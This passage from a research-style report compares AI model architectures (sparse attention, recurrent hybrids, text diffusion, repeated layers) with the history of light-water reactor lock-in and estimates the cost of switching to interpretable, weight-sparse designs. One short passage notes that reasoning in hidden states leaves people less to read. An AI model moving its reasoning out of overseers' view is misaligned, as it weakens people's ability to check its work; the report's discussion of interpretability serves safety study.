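| MiniMax | M3 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 |
| Tencent | Hy4 (preview) | August 2026 |
| Mistral | A model with a trillion weights | 29 October 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, or 4 November |

About three months after releasing K3, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by converting K3's 24 full-attention layers to DeepSeek's design through further training. In October, MiniMax, which had defended full attention a year earlier, released a successor to M3 that uses sparse attention in all 60 layers.

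Experiments on smaller models suggest why sparse attention works and where it may fail. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reads texts of 128,000 tokens. The researchers picked the best blocks of text for it, and these held about 4 per cent of the positions but received 82 per cent of the attention. Most of what full attention reads therefore contributes little. But when the model had to select blocks, it did worse on tasks that depend on the whole text, such as finding the most frequent words. MiniMax's sliding windows had failed at the same kind of task.

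Sparse attention changed only the lowest of the four levels and, as with MiniMax's M3, left the rest of the transformer in place.

### Hybrids with recurrent layers

Hybrids go further by removing attention from most layers. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers are recurrent and the other 24 use attention, in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Each head in a recurrent layer keeps a 128-by-128 table of numbers and updates it at every token.

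To illustrate the update, suppose a table has two rows that hold the numbers 8 and 4. A new token arrives with the key (1, 0), which points to the first row, and the value 10. The layer uses the token to compute how much of each row to keep, here 0.5 and 1, and how strongly to write, here 0.5.

1. The layer fades the old contents, which leaves 4 and 4.
2. It looks up the key, finds 4, and removes half of that, leaving 2 and 4.
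3. It adds half of the new value, which gives 7 and 4.
4. A later token can read the table with its own list. (1, 0) returns 7 and (0, 1) returns 4.

Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3.5, works similarly but fades every row of a table at the same rate, so the second row would also have lost half its contents. K3 fades each row at its own rate, so one row can retain a fact from early in a document while another stores information from the current sentence.

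The attention layers retrieve exact details that the tables have lost. They store a compressed form of each token's data, which takes less than a fortieth of the usual space. codepointer calculates that K3's recurrent layers need about 222 mebibytes for a text of any length, and its attention layers add 27 kibibytes per token. At a million tokens the total is about 27 gibibytes, compared with 105 gibibytes if all 93 layers used the compressed attention. Below about 2,900 tokens, the hybrid needs more memory than the all-attention version would.

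Moonshot had to do much of the engineering that had deterred MiniMax from using recurrent layers in 2025. As in Mamba-2, its kernels process tokens in chunks. Each chunk holds 16 tokens, so a million tokens take 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million. Moonshot also changed the fading rule so that a row always keeps at least 0.7 per cent of its contents, which lets the kernel use the matrix circuits more fully. Existing prefix caching did not work with the new layers, so Moonshot wrote a version that did and contributed it to vLLM. Kimi says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the project. Other developers can now use this work for free.

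Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over K2, but credits it to the new architecture together with better training and data, so the recurrent layers' share is unknown. It also reports that K3 scored 42 per cent on a long programming test, against 35 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but notes that Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. In independent tests, Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its general index, behind Fable 5 at 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. A hybrid can therefore come close to the best closed models of its time, but K3 was also the largest open model yet, so the hybrid design may not have contributed to its score.

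Alibaba's Qwen team reached the same design after less promising early results. Its 80-billion-weight trial model of 2025, Qwen3-Next, did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B, according to Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*. But Qwen3-Next had trained on 15 trillion tokens and the older models on 36 trillion, so the comparison was weak evidence about the architecture. In February 2026, the team went ahead with Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. According to Qwen, its 60 layers are arranged in 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, noted that the team presented cheap serving as a benefit of the design. By August, Alibaba was using the same three-to-one pattern in a model with 2.4 trillion weights.

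Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family uses even less attention. One model built on Nemotron 3 Super has 40 Mamba-2 layers, 40 mixture-of-experts layers and only 8 attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion weights. In Nvidia's tests, Nemotron 3 Nano, the family's smallest model of 2025, had 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a transformer of similar size, on prompts of 8,000 tokens with answers of 16,000. But the score of Nano's base version on a test of finding details in long texts fell from 74.5 at 128,000 tokens to 54.2 at a million, the longest text the family supports. Nvidia had trained it on texts of up to 512,000 tokens.

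Developers did not agree on the best design even as these models came out. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* lists the dates of four Chinese releases in early 2026. Kimi K2.5, which stored compressed data but still attended to every token, appeared on 27 January. GLM-5, with sparse attention, and MiniMax M2.5, with full attention, both appeared on 11 February, and the hybrid Qwen3.5 followed within a week.

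### What the counts show, and what they leave out

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the designs in the gallery's 101 entries. Fifteen combine attention with linear-attention layers such as Gated DeltaNet, and seven use Mamba-type layers. Of the 101 entries, only xLSTM 7B, one of the seven, has no self-attention, so the other 21 entries with recurrent layers also use attention. Only three entries use the original 2017 form of attention as their main mechanism. In 65 entries, groups of attention heads share stored data, an approach that Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* describes as less resource-intensive and easy to adopt.

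These are counts of entries, not of independent decisions. Several versions of Nemotron 3 appear separately, for example, and GPT-2 is from 2019. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* gives a better idea of the trend. Among the releases it could classify, mixed designs rose from none of six in 2022–23 to 9 of 25 in 2024–25 and 17 of 27 in 2026. Its definition of a hybrid is broad, however, and includes models that only mix different kinds of attention. The survey's list of eleven leading models allows a finer division:

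| Design | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |
| Sliding windows with some full attention | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Sparse or compressed attention in most or all layers, no recurrent layers | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 |
| Recurrent layers with full attention | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B |
| Recurrent layers with sparse attention | GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |

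Full attention remains competitive. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its model ranked first or second among open-weight models on most programming and agent tests at release, but was further behind on scientific reasoning. These are the developers' own comparisons.

A catalogue of open models cannot show which attention designs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer but did not publish its attention design. Any of the three could have kept full attention, adopted a hybrid, or changed more than once without outsiders knowing. Prices and speeds offer only weak clues because they also depend on chips and profit margins. Closed developers may also choose differently from open-weight developers, many of whom have less computing power and so have more reason to accept a small loss of quality to reduce the computation that long texts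 require.

### Text diffusion and reasoning in hidden states

Some developers have changed how a model produces text. A text diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and repeats. A diffusion model that fills a 256-token passage in 32 passes produces eight tokens per pass on average, whereas an ordinary model produces one and needs 256 passes.

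But each diffusion pass processes the entire passage. In the simplest version, 32 passes over 256 positions require 8,192 position updates, 32 times as many as an ordinary model that reuses its stored data. Diffusion can still be faster for a single user, because the chip would otherwise spend most of its time waiting for data. The advantage shrinks when the chip serves many users at once.

Artificial Analysis measured the smaller Mercury Coder model, which the start-up Inception released in 2025, at 1,109 tokens a second on an H100. Google claimed 1,479 for its experimental Gemini Diffusion that May. In Google's tests, Gemini Diffusion scored slightly higher than the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on one programming test (30.9 to 28.5) but much lower on hard science questions (40.4 to 56.5). These early diffusion models were much faster than ordinary models but far below the best in quality.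 Mercury still uses a transformer to make its predictions, so diffusion can replace token-by-token generation without changing any of the four levels.

A second group of designs moves reasoning out of the text, which also leaves people less to read. In Coconut, an experiment that Meta researchers published in December 2024, the model feeds its final internal state, a list of numbers, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Using the small model GPT-2, Coconut scored 34.1 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 42.9 per cent for written reasoning. On a logic task that required searching among many paths, it scored 97 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning.

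Larger models have begun to do more hidden computation in a simpler way, by running some layers more than once. According to Raschka's gallery, GLM-5.4 of November 2026 runs its first 26 layers once, the next 28 twice and the last 24 once, so each token passes through 106 layers in a 78-layer model. Inkling 2 Mini, from the same month, runs its middle 12 layers three times. Repeating layers takes fewer weights than adding new ones, but no less computation. Both models are still transformers. The gallery describes designs without testing them, so it does not show how much the repetition helps.

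### Neural operators and world models

Neural operators solve physics problems, such as predicting how a fluid will move. They learn to turn one field of values, such as today's air pressure over a region, into another, such as tomorrow's. The Fourier neural operator of 2020 splits the field into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer waves by learned weights and adds the waves up again. It does not use an attention mechanism. Its inventors reported that it ran up to a thousand times faster than conventional solvers.

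In an independent 2024 review, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim found that 60 of 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat standard methods on fluid-related equations had compared it with a weak version of the standard method. The evidence is stronger in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a learned model into daily use in February 2025 and found it up to 20 per cent better than its physics-based model on some measures. The core of that system is a transformer with sliding-window attention, so the transformer has spread into a field where physics-based methods were established first.

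World models predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes at 24 frames a second that a user can move through, and the company said they stay consistent for a few minutes. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and reported that robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80 per cent of the time. These are company results on narrow tasks, and they do not show that world models could replace language models in general work. Like language models, V-JEPA 2 uses a transformer, so it differs from them mainly in what it learns to predict.

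### Replaceable parts and a fixed core

Open-weight developers were clearly not locked into full attention during these two years, which can be read as a sign that the field is flexible. Alibaba scaled a hybrid architecture from an 80-billion-weight trial to a 2.4-trillion-weight model in about a year, and Moonshot changed the attention mechanism in an even larger model within months.

The other reading stresses what stayed. All eleven leading open-weight models learn their weights from data, rely mainly on large matrix products and keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens. Most of the larger departures also use transformers. The changes that spread fastest tended to be those that let developers keep the most:

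| Change | What developers could keep | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The whole pretrained model | Several leading developers in six months |
| Sparse attention | Most trained weights and much of the serving software | At least seven large open-weight developers in about 13 months |
| Recurrent layers | Chips, data and feed-forward design, but often not the trained weights | From trials in 2024 to 5 of 11 leading open-weight models in 2026 |
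| Text diffusion | Chips, data and transformer layers, but not the usual way of generating text | A few products and experiments in 2025 |

Switching costs would produce this pattern, but caution would too, because a small change to a working model is less likely to damage it. Four cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different levels. Full attention became less common after long reasoning made its cost obvious to the companies paying for it. Learned weights and matrix products have not been similarly expensive for developers, so their continued use does not show whether developers cannot replace them or have had no reason to try.

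## Light-water reactors as a precedent

The nuclear power industry has a much longer record of trying to replace an established design. In the 1950s engineers built or planned more than a dozen kinds of reactor, but one family, light-water reactors, now makes up about nine tenths of the world's nuclear generating capacity. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light water won largely because the US Navy had developed it early for submarines, although experts considered other designs better. The usefulness of this history as a warning about AI depends on whether light water really was inferior and how closely AI models resemble power stations as investments.

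### Four kinds of reactor

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons. A coolant carries the heat away, and in most designs a moderator slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Light-water reactors use ordinary water and need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split kind. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium.

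| Reactor | Coolant | Moderator | If cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water, usually under high pressure | The same water | Losing the water stops the chain reaction, but the fuel can melt within hours |
| Gas-graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Graphite | The graphite warms slowly, which gives operators more time; some small designs need no pumps |
| Heavy-water (Canadian type) | Heavy water in pressure tubes | A separate tank of heavy water | The chain reaction briefly speeds up, so shutdown must be fast; the tank absorbs some heat |
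| Molten-salt | Liquid salt with the fuel dissolved in it | Usually graphite | The salt can drain into tanks that cool by themselves, but it is corrosive and highly radioactive |

Stopping the chain reaction does not stop the heat, because the radioactive products in the fuel continue to decay. If a reactor has run for T seconds, the share of full power that remains t seconds after shutdown is roughly

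0.066[t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

After a year of operation, a reactor still produces about 1.1 per cent of its full heat output an hour after shutdown and about 0.47 per cent after a day. In a large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.47 per cent is 14 megawatts, enough to boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour. A light-water reactor therefore needs a dependable supply of water long after shutdown.

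### How light water took the lead

Cowan's history begins with the submarine programme of Hyman Rickover, then a US Navy captain. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) describes how Alvin Weinberg and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested using pressurised water in the submarine reactor. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be small, and naval engineers already understood water systems. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955 with a pressurised-water reactor. Rickover also developed a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which was used in the *Seawolf*. That submarine had leaks, and the Navy eventually replaced its reactor with a pressurised-water one.

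The first American civilian plant came from the same programme. After President Eisenhower cut the funding for an aircraft-carrier reactor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran US nuclear development, turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. It opened in December 1957 and cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. The next large pressurised-water plant, Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, reached full power in January 1961 and cost 23 per cent less than planned.

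Light water did not yet lead in Europe, where Britain had opened its gas-graphite plant at Calder Hall in 1956 and France was developing a similar design. Both had chosen reactors that could run on natural uranium because enriched uranium was expensive and the United States dominated its supply. In 1958 the US government agreed to support American reactors in Europe with loans and enriched fuel. Only three plants followed, in Italy, France and West Germany, but they gave European companies experience with light water.

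The fixed-price contracts of the 1960s had a larger effect. General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a guaranteed price that was competitive with fossil fuels. Touran counts 12 light-water plants that General Electric and Westinghouse sold to ten utilities on such terms between 1963 and 1966; other histories count 13. The manufacturers struggled to make money on these plants. The contracts resemble the early subsidies that Liebowitz and Margolis thought could rescue a better technology, except that here the manufacturers subsidised the one already ahead. American utilities ordered about 50 more reactors in 1966 and 1967, and 218 in all, according to *History of Technology Policy*, though they later cancelled many.

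Gas-graphite reactors quickly lost their remaining markets. France sold its last such plant to Spain in 1967 and switched its own programme to light water two years later. By the end of 1975, only Canada's heavy-water design remained as potential competition to light water, according to a history of the industry by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Britain continued with an improved gas-cooled design and did not open a light-water power station until 1995.

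Cowan explains this sequence mainly by learning, one of the sources of increasing returns in Arthur's model. Each light-water plant gave its builders experience that no rival had. Learning clearly mattered in operation. American plants produced under 60 per cent of their maximum output around 1980 and more than 90 per cent in recent decades. Operators of other kinds of reactor also learned from experience. But most of this improvement in American plants came after light water had won, so it helps explain why the design stayed dominant more than why it became dominant.

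### Was light water inferior?

Much of the case against light water rests on the judgement of engineers. In a 1989 paper, Arthur reported an expectation in much of the engineering literature that gas-cooled reactors would have been superior "given equal development", citing a 1981 article by Harold Agnew. Agnew was then president of General Atomic, which was trying to sell gas-cooled reactors, so he had an interest in the conclusion, as August Dvorak did with his keyboard. The comparison is also hypothetical, because the two designs had not received equal development.

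John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, argues that light-water reactors are inferior because they use fuel inefficiently and handle waste poorly. The industry classes 96 per cent of spent fuel as waste, although other reactors could use it. This is a physical disadvantage, but it matters little economically as long as uranium is cheap. Lindberg notes that new uranium discoveries also made recycling less urgent.

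Touran offers the simpler explanation that light water succeeded because its early plants worked and most of their American rivals did not. The light-water plants at Yankee Rowe and at Dresden in Illinois ran well. Among the rivals, the Fermi-1 sodium reactor near Detroit partly melted. At the sodium-cooled reactor in Hallam, Nebraska, the metal cladding around the graphite ruptured, and the operators entombed the plant by 1969. At Piqua in Ohio, an oil-like coolant left hard carbon deposits that obstructed control rods and fuel.

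The Navy contributed to those results, because it had already paid for suitable pumps, valves and welding methods. But the Navy had also funded sodium reactors, and Hallam's designers tested a full-size fuel-handling machine in hot sodium before they built the plant. So light water's advantage over sodium looks largely real.

Gas-cooled reactors also had a serious trial in Britain, which supported them for decades. Yet its Dungeness B plant, ordered in 1965, first produced electricity in 1983. The delay owed much to bad management and an unfinished design, so it is poor evidence against gas-cooled reactors in general. But it makes it hard to argue that gas cooling lost only for lack of support.

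Molten salt had no comparable trial. An 8-megawatt experimental reactor at Oak Ridge ran very well in the late 1960s, and Weinberg's team wanted to build a larger demonstration plant. Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the AEC, cut the programme to focus spending on the sodium-cooled fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it consumed. Shaw also ended the work on Piqua's oil-like coolants and on a high-temperature gas reactor at Los Alamos, so several alternatives lost their funding to another alternative, the breeder, rather than directly to light water. The government later cancelled the breeder's demonstration plant as well.

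Canada kept heavy water because it had worked on heavy-water reactors since the Second World War, had plenty of uranium and had no enrichment plants. Its design used many small pressure tubes, so Canadian industry did not need to make the huge steel vessels of a light-water plant. A government company developed the reactors, and Ontario's public utility bought them. Several of these plants were among the most reliable in the world in the 1970s and 1980s. Their record is the best evidence that light water was not the only workable choice, although it does not show that heavy water would have been cheaper elsewhere, since making heavy water is expensive.

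*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and says that light water blocked solutions that were both safer and more economical. The record does not support so strong a claim, because no rival had shown both advantages in a full-size plant. On the evidence then available, choosing light water was at worst second-degree path dependence. Ending the molten-salt programme is a better candidate for an avoidable mistake, because the next step was known and small compared with the breeder programme. Touran notes that most of the cancelled programmes expected to need another five to ten years, and that engineers have conclusively ruled out very few reactor designs.

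### How safety adapted to the design

Submarine reactors are small, but utilities wanted large plants because they expected them to produce cheaper electricity. Shippingport generated 60 megawatts of electricity, and by the early 1970s manufacturers were building plants that generated more than 1,000. If a reactor doubles in every dimension, its volume and heat grow eightfold while its surface grows only fourfold. Each square metre of surface must then shed twice as much heat, so a large core needs active cooling more than a small one does.

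Engineers had relied on the containment, the strong building around a reactor, to hold radioactive material after an accident. In 1967 a government task force recognised that a melted core might break through the containment of a large plant. Safety then depended more on preventing a meltdown, and manufacturers added emergency pumps, water tanks and diesel generators as separate systems around the established reactor design.

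Duplicate equipment helps much less if the copies can fail together. Suppose each of two emergency pumps fails in one emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in one emergency out of 10,000. But if a flood also disables both in one emergency out of 1,000, the total risk is about 1.1 in 1,000, which is eleven times higher. A third identical pump in the same basement would hardly reduce it. The usual remedy, described in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), is to use equipment of different designs or from different manufacturers. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup power supply. As Longreads explains, Japan's light-water reactors needed uninterrupted power to keep water moving around the core, and three of them melted down.

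Weinberg objected to this change of scale, not to light water itself. He had proposed pressurised water for submarines, and when Oyster Creek was sold he told his laboratory that "economic nuclear power is here!" In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era*, he recalled that containment was no longer a sure safeguard once reactors became very large, so emergency cooling became crucial. He pressed for more safety research and for molten-salt reactors, clashed with Shaw and with a powerful member of Congress, and lost his post as director of Oak Ridge in 1973.

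Licensing rules came to reflect the same design. The AEC's general design criteria of 1971 set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants, and its later rules specified how emergency cooling had to perform. A company with a gas-cooled or molten-salt reactor had to argue, rule by rule, which requirements applied. Lindberg considers this a particular problem in countries that copied the detailed, legalistic American approach. The rules were a reasonable response to the plants utilities were building, but they made unfamiliar designs slower and more expensive to approve.

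The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 renewed interest in other reactor designs. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed both improvements to light-water reactors and other types of reactor that might be safer. The improved light-water reactors reached the market first. In 1999 US regulators certified Westinghouse's AP600, which stores water above the reactor so that gravity and natural circulation can cool it for three days without power. Its larger successor, the AP1000, entered service in China in 2018. Engineers thus did develop a safer reactor, contrary to the argument in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* that dependence on light water kept them from doing so even after severe accidents. But it was still a light-water design, and the first plant began operating almost four decades after Three Mile Island.

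### Other reactors in 2026

On 9 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, approved construction of four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The permit was the first in the US for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026, according to the NRC's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

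Each Xe-100 produces 200 megawatts of heat and 80 of electricity. A day after shutdown, the formula above gives less than 1 megawatt of heat, against 14 for the large reactor. The Xe-100's fuel consists of small particles whose coatings hold in radioactive material up to very high temperatures. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the expected emergency planning zone is 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for conventional light-water plants. However, replacing a 1,000-megawatt plant would take 12 or 13 Xe-100s.

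The NRC reviewed the Texas application with a method that does not assume a particular reactor. The applicant lists possible accidents, estimates how often each would occur and how much radiation it would release, and compares the results with a limit that is stricter for more frequent accidents. The equipment needed to stay within the limit then receives the closest scrutiny. An applicant whose plant doesn't need emergency pumps can therefore show this in the analysis and doesn't have to request an exemption from a rule that requires them. A 2019 law required the NRC to create a licensing framework open to any reactor technology by the end of 2027.

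The review took less than 18 months, but approval does not guarantee that the plant will be built. Dow has not decided whether to build it, and Martucci (2026) does not expect a decision before 2028 (*Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*). The reactors would also need an operating licence. In Wyoming, TerraPower is preparing the site for Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor. Its main contractor withdrew in September, but TerraPower still plans to start operating the reactor in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). TerraPower also has to create a supply chain, which light-water companies already have. *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports 12 new awards to suppliers.

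China is further ahead with alternatives to light-water reactors. Its HTR-PM plant, which has two gas-cooled reactors that each produce 250 megawatts of heat, entered commercial operation in December 2023. In tests earlier that year, operators cut off the cooling to each reactor in turn, and both cooled down without emergency systems. China also started a 2-megawatt experimental molten-salt reactor in 2023. Most of the reactors it is building are still light-water reactors. Public funding has let China try other designs but has not yet made them the cheaper choice for most new plants.

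### How closely AI resembles nuclear power

Few writers on AI have used reactor history to study lock-in. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The works cover its early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but competition between reactor designs is not among the review's themes. *A narrowing of AI research?* does make the connection, citing Cowan's study for its example of a design that military demand locked in. It argues that AI faces a similar risk, partly because nobody who pays to preserve alternatives can capture the full benefit.

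| Feature | Light-water reactors | Present AI designs | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sponsor with other aims | The Navy wanted a compact submarine engine | Buyers of video games paid for the development of GPUs | Close for chips, loose for the transformer |
| Head start | Naval research, then fixed-price plants | Years of work on kernels and training recipes | Close |
| Lifetime of equipment | 50 years or more | Five or six years for chips in company accounts | Poor |
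| Buyers | Many utilities, most with a few plants each | A few developers that design their own models | Poor |
| Licensing | Regulators approve each plant, under rules long based on light water | No general requirement to license an architecture | Poor |
| Copying | Needs specialised factories, suppliers and trained staff | Developers can reuse published designs and code | Poor |

The Navy chose the light-water reactor for its own needs, and civilian plants inherited that choice. Game players created a market for GPUs, but GPUs suit several other kinds of network as well as transformers. If AI inherited a bias from them, it is towards large matrix products rather than full attention.

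The lifetimes of the two technologies differ even more. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, water-cooled reactors have proved they can run for more than 50 years, and owners who must live with their choice that long value a track record highly. Dow and X-energy, the designer of the Xe-100, signed their development agreement in 2023 and hope to start the plant early in the 2030s. Alibaba took about a year to go from a trial hybrid model to one with 2.4 trillion weights. An AI developer can correct a bad choice in its next model instead of living with it for decades, as a utility may have to.

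Having fewer buyers also makes coordination easier. The ten utilities that bought the fixed-price plants bought little more than one each on average, so none could expect to recover the cost of developing a new reactor from its own purchases. A large AI developer might recover the cost of a new architecture from its own use of it. Smaller developers could perhaps follow the example of Yankee Rowe, where ten New England utilities formed a consortium to pay for the whole plant. It became one of the most successful early demonstrations of a pressurised-water reactor. The same arrangement would solve the problem in the earlier example of three developers who would together gain 900 million dollars from a 400-million-dollar switch.

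*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* warns against transferring reactor safety methods directly, partly because reactors follow a few well-understood designs while AI systems can take many forms. Nearly all of today's leading models are variants of the transformer, so that difference is smaller among them. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor will produce after shutdown, but nobody has a similar formula for what an AI agent will do when a safeguard fails, and this may be the more important difference.

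Two lessons about testing new designs apply to both fields. Touran found that many reactor programmes met their worst problems only at the prototype stage or later, after small experiments had gone well. MiniMax similarly discovered its hybrid's weakness in multi-hop reasoning only at a larger scale. Funding many small trials may therefore not be enough to find a real alternative. Shaw's decisions illustrate the risk of the opposite approach. A government or company that puts all its money for alternatives into one favoured successor can end promising work elsewhere and be left with no alternative if that successor fails.

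*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) draws a lesson about safety instead. It compares the devices engineers added to early reactors with the alignment training developers give a model after it has acquired its abilities, and calls for building values in from the start. Its example is Chernobyl, whose reactor used water as coolant and graphite as moderator, so losing water could speed up the chain reaction instead of stopping it. The accident supports the paper's point that a dangerous design is hard to make safe with additions. But it is weak evidence about lock-in to light water, and the AP1000 shows that engineers can sometimes build safety into an established design. The paper's own proposal takes this approach, since it would keep the transformer and rewrite the training data.

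Reactor history also gives little reason to expect an accident to lead to a change of design. The think tank CNAS (2025) cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Some of that fall had other causes, since American orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Still, Lindberg finds no push by governments or utilities for other types of reactor after the accidents, and expects a loss of confidence in light water to end nuclear programmes rather than shift them to other designs. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead, whereas many AI users have no such ready substitute. A serious AI accident might therefore put more pressure on developers to change their designs, but only if a tested alternative existed by then.

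## The cost of switching to interpretable or verifiable designs

If developers were pressed to change their designs, the replacements most useful for safety would be ones that people could inspect or check. Interpretable-by-design models let people read parts of the computation without having to reconstruct them after training. Verifiable designs have a stated property that a program can prove or check. Researchers have built small examples of both, but none is nearly as capable as the leading models.

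A developer that switched to an interpretable or verifiable design might need more computation to reach the same ability. It would also have to redevelop its tools and training recipe, and its rivals would advance in the meantime.

Past trends give a rough way to compare extra computation with lost time. The fourfold yearly growth in training computation and the eight-month halving of the computation needed for a given performance together made frontier training about 11.3 times more effective each year (4 × 2^1.5). If a design needs m times as much computation for the same ability, a developer with the same budget as its rivals is behind them by about

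ln m / ln 11.3 years

| Computation needed, compared with a transformer | Cost of matching a $300 million training run | Time behind on an equal budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | $330 million | 2 weeks |
| 2 times | $600 million | 3 months |
| 10 times | $3 billion | 11 months |
| 100 times | $30 billion | 23 months |
| 1,000 times | $300 billion | 34 months |

Likewise, a developer that spends six months rebuilding its tools falls as far behind as it would with a 3.4-fold computation penalty. These figures assume that the penalty is the same at every scale and that later improvements help both designs equally. Many improvements to transformers don't help other designs, so the delay would probably be longer.

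### Transformers with most of their weights removed

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron (one unit of a feed-forward layer) connects to thousands of others. A concept can be spread over many neurons, and each neuron can help represent many concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to prevent this by forcing most weights to zero. After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. Training starts with all the weights, and the number kept falls over roughly the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

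The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program removed as much of the model as it could while keeping the average error at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. The remaining connections were the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

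The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another identifies it as single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the quoted text.

The team used another circuit to predict a mistake. To judge how deeply lists are nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 80 tokens average 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 for one bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and the complete model did. So did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the size of a circuit, because the explanation predicted the model's behavior on new inputs. But the team explained only three circuits by hand, chose them for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a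 day of a researcher's time on each.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights to find out how much of the rest of such a model is readable. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it under the rule lowers the error to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 per cent of the effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent.

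About 15 per cent of the surviving weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed reliably on new text, compared with 9.6 per cent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to explain, but most surviving weights still have no reliable short explanation.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. MiniMax's M3 uses about 23 billion weights for each token, roughly a thousand times as many. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the same two limits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) adds that conclusions about circuits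 vary with the method used to extract and compare them.

Existing chips and software account for part of the computation penalty. A GPU's matrix circuits process whole blocks of numbers, so they multiply the zero weights too. The H100's general-purpose circuits are much slower but could skip the zeros. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the model could in theory run about 60 times faster on them than on the matrix circuits, though reading scattered weights from memory would reduce the gain.

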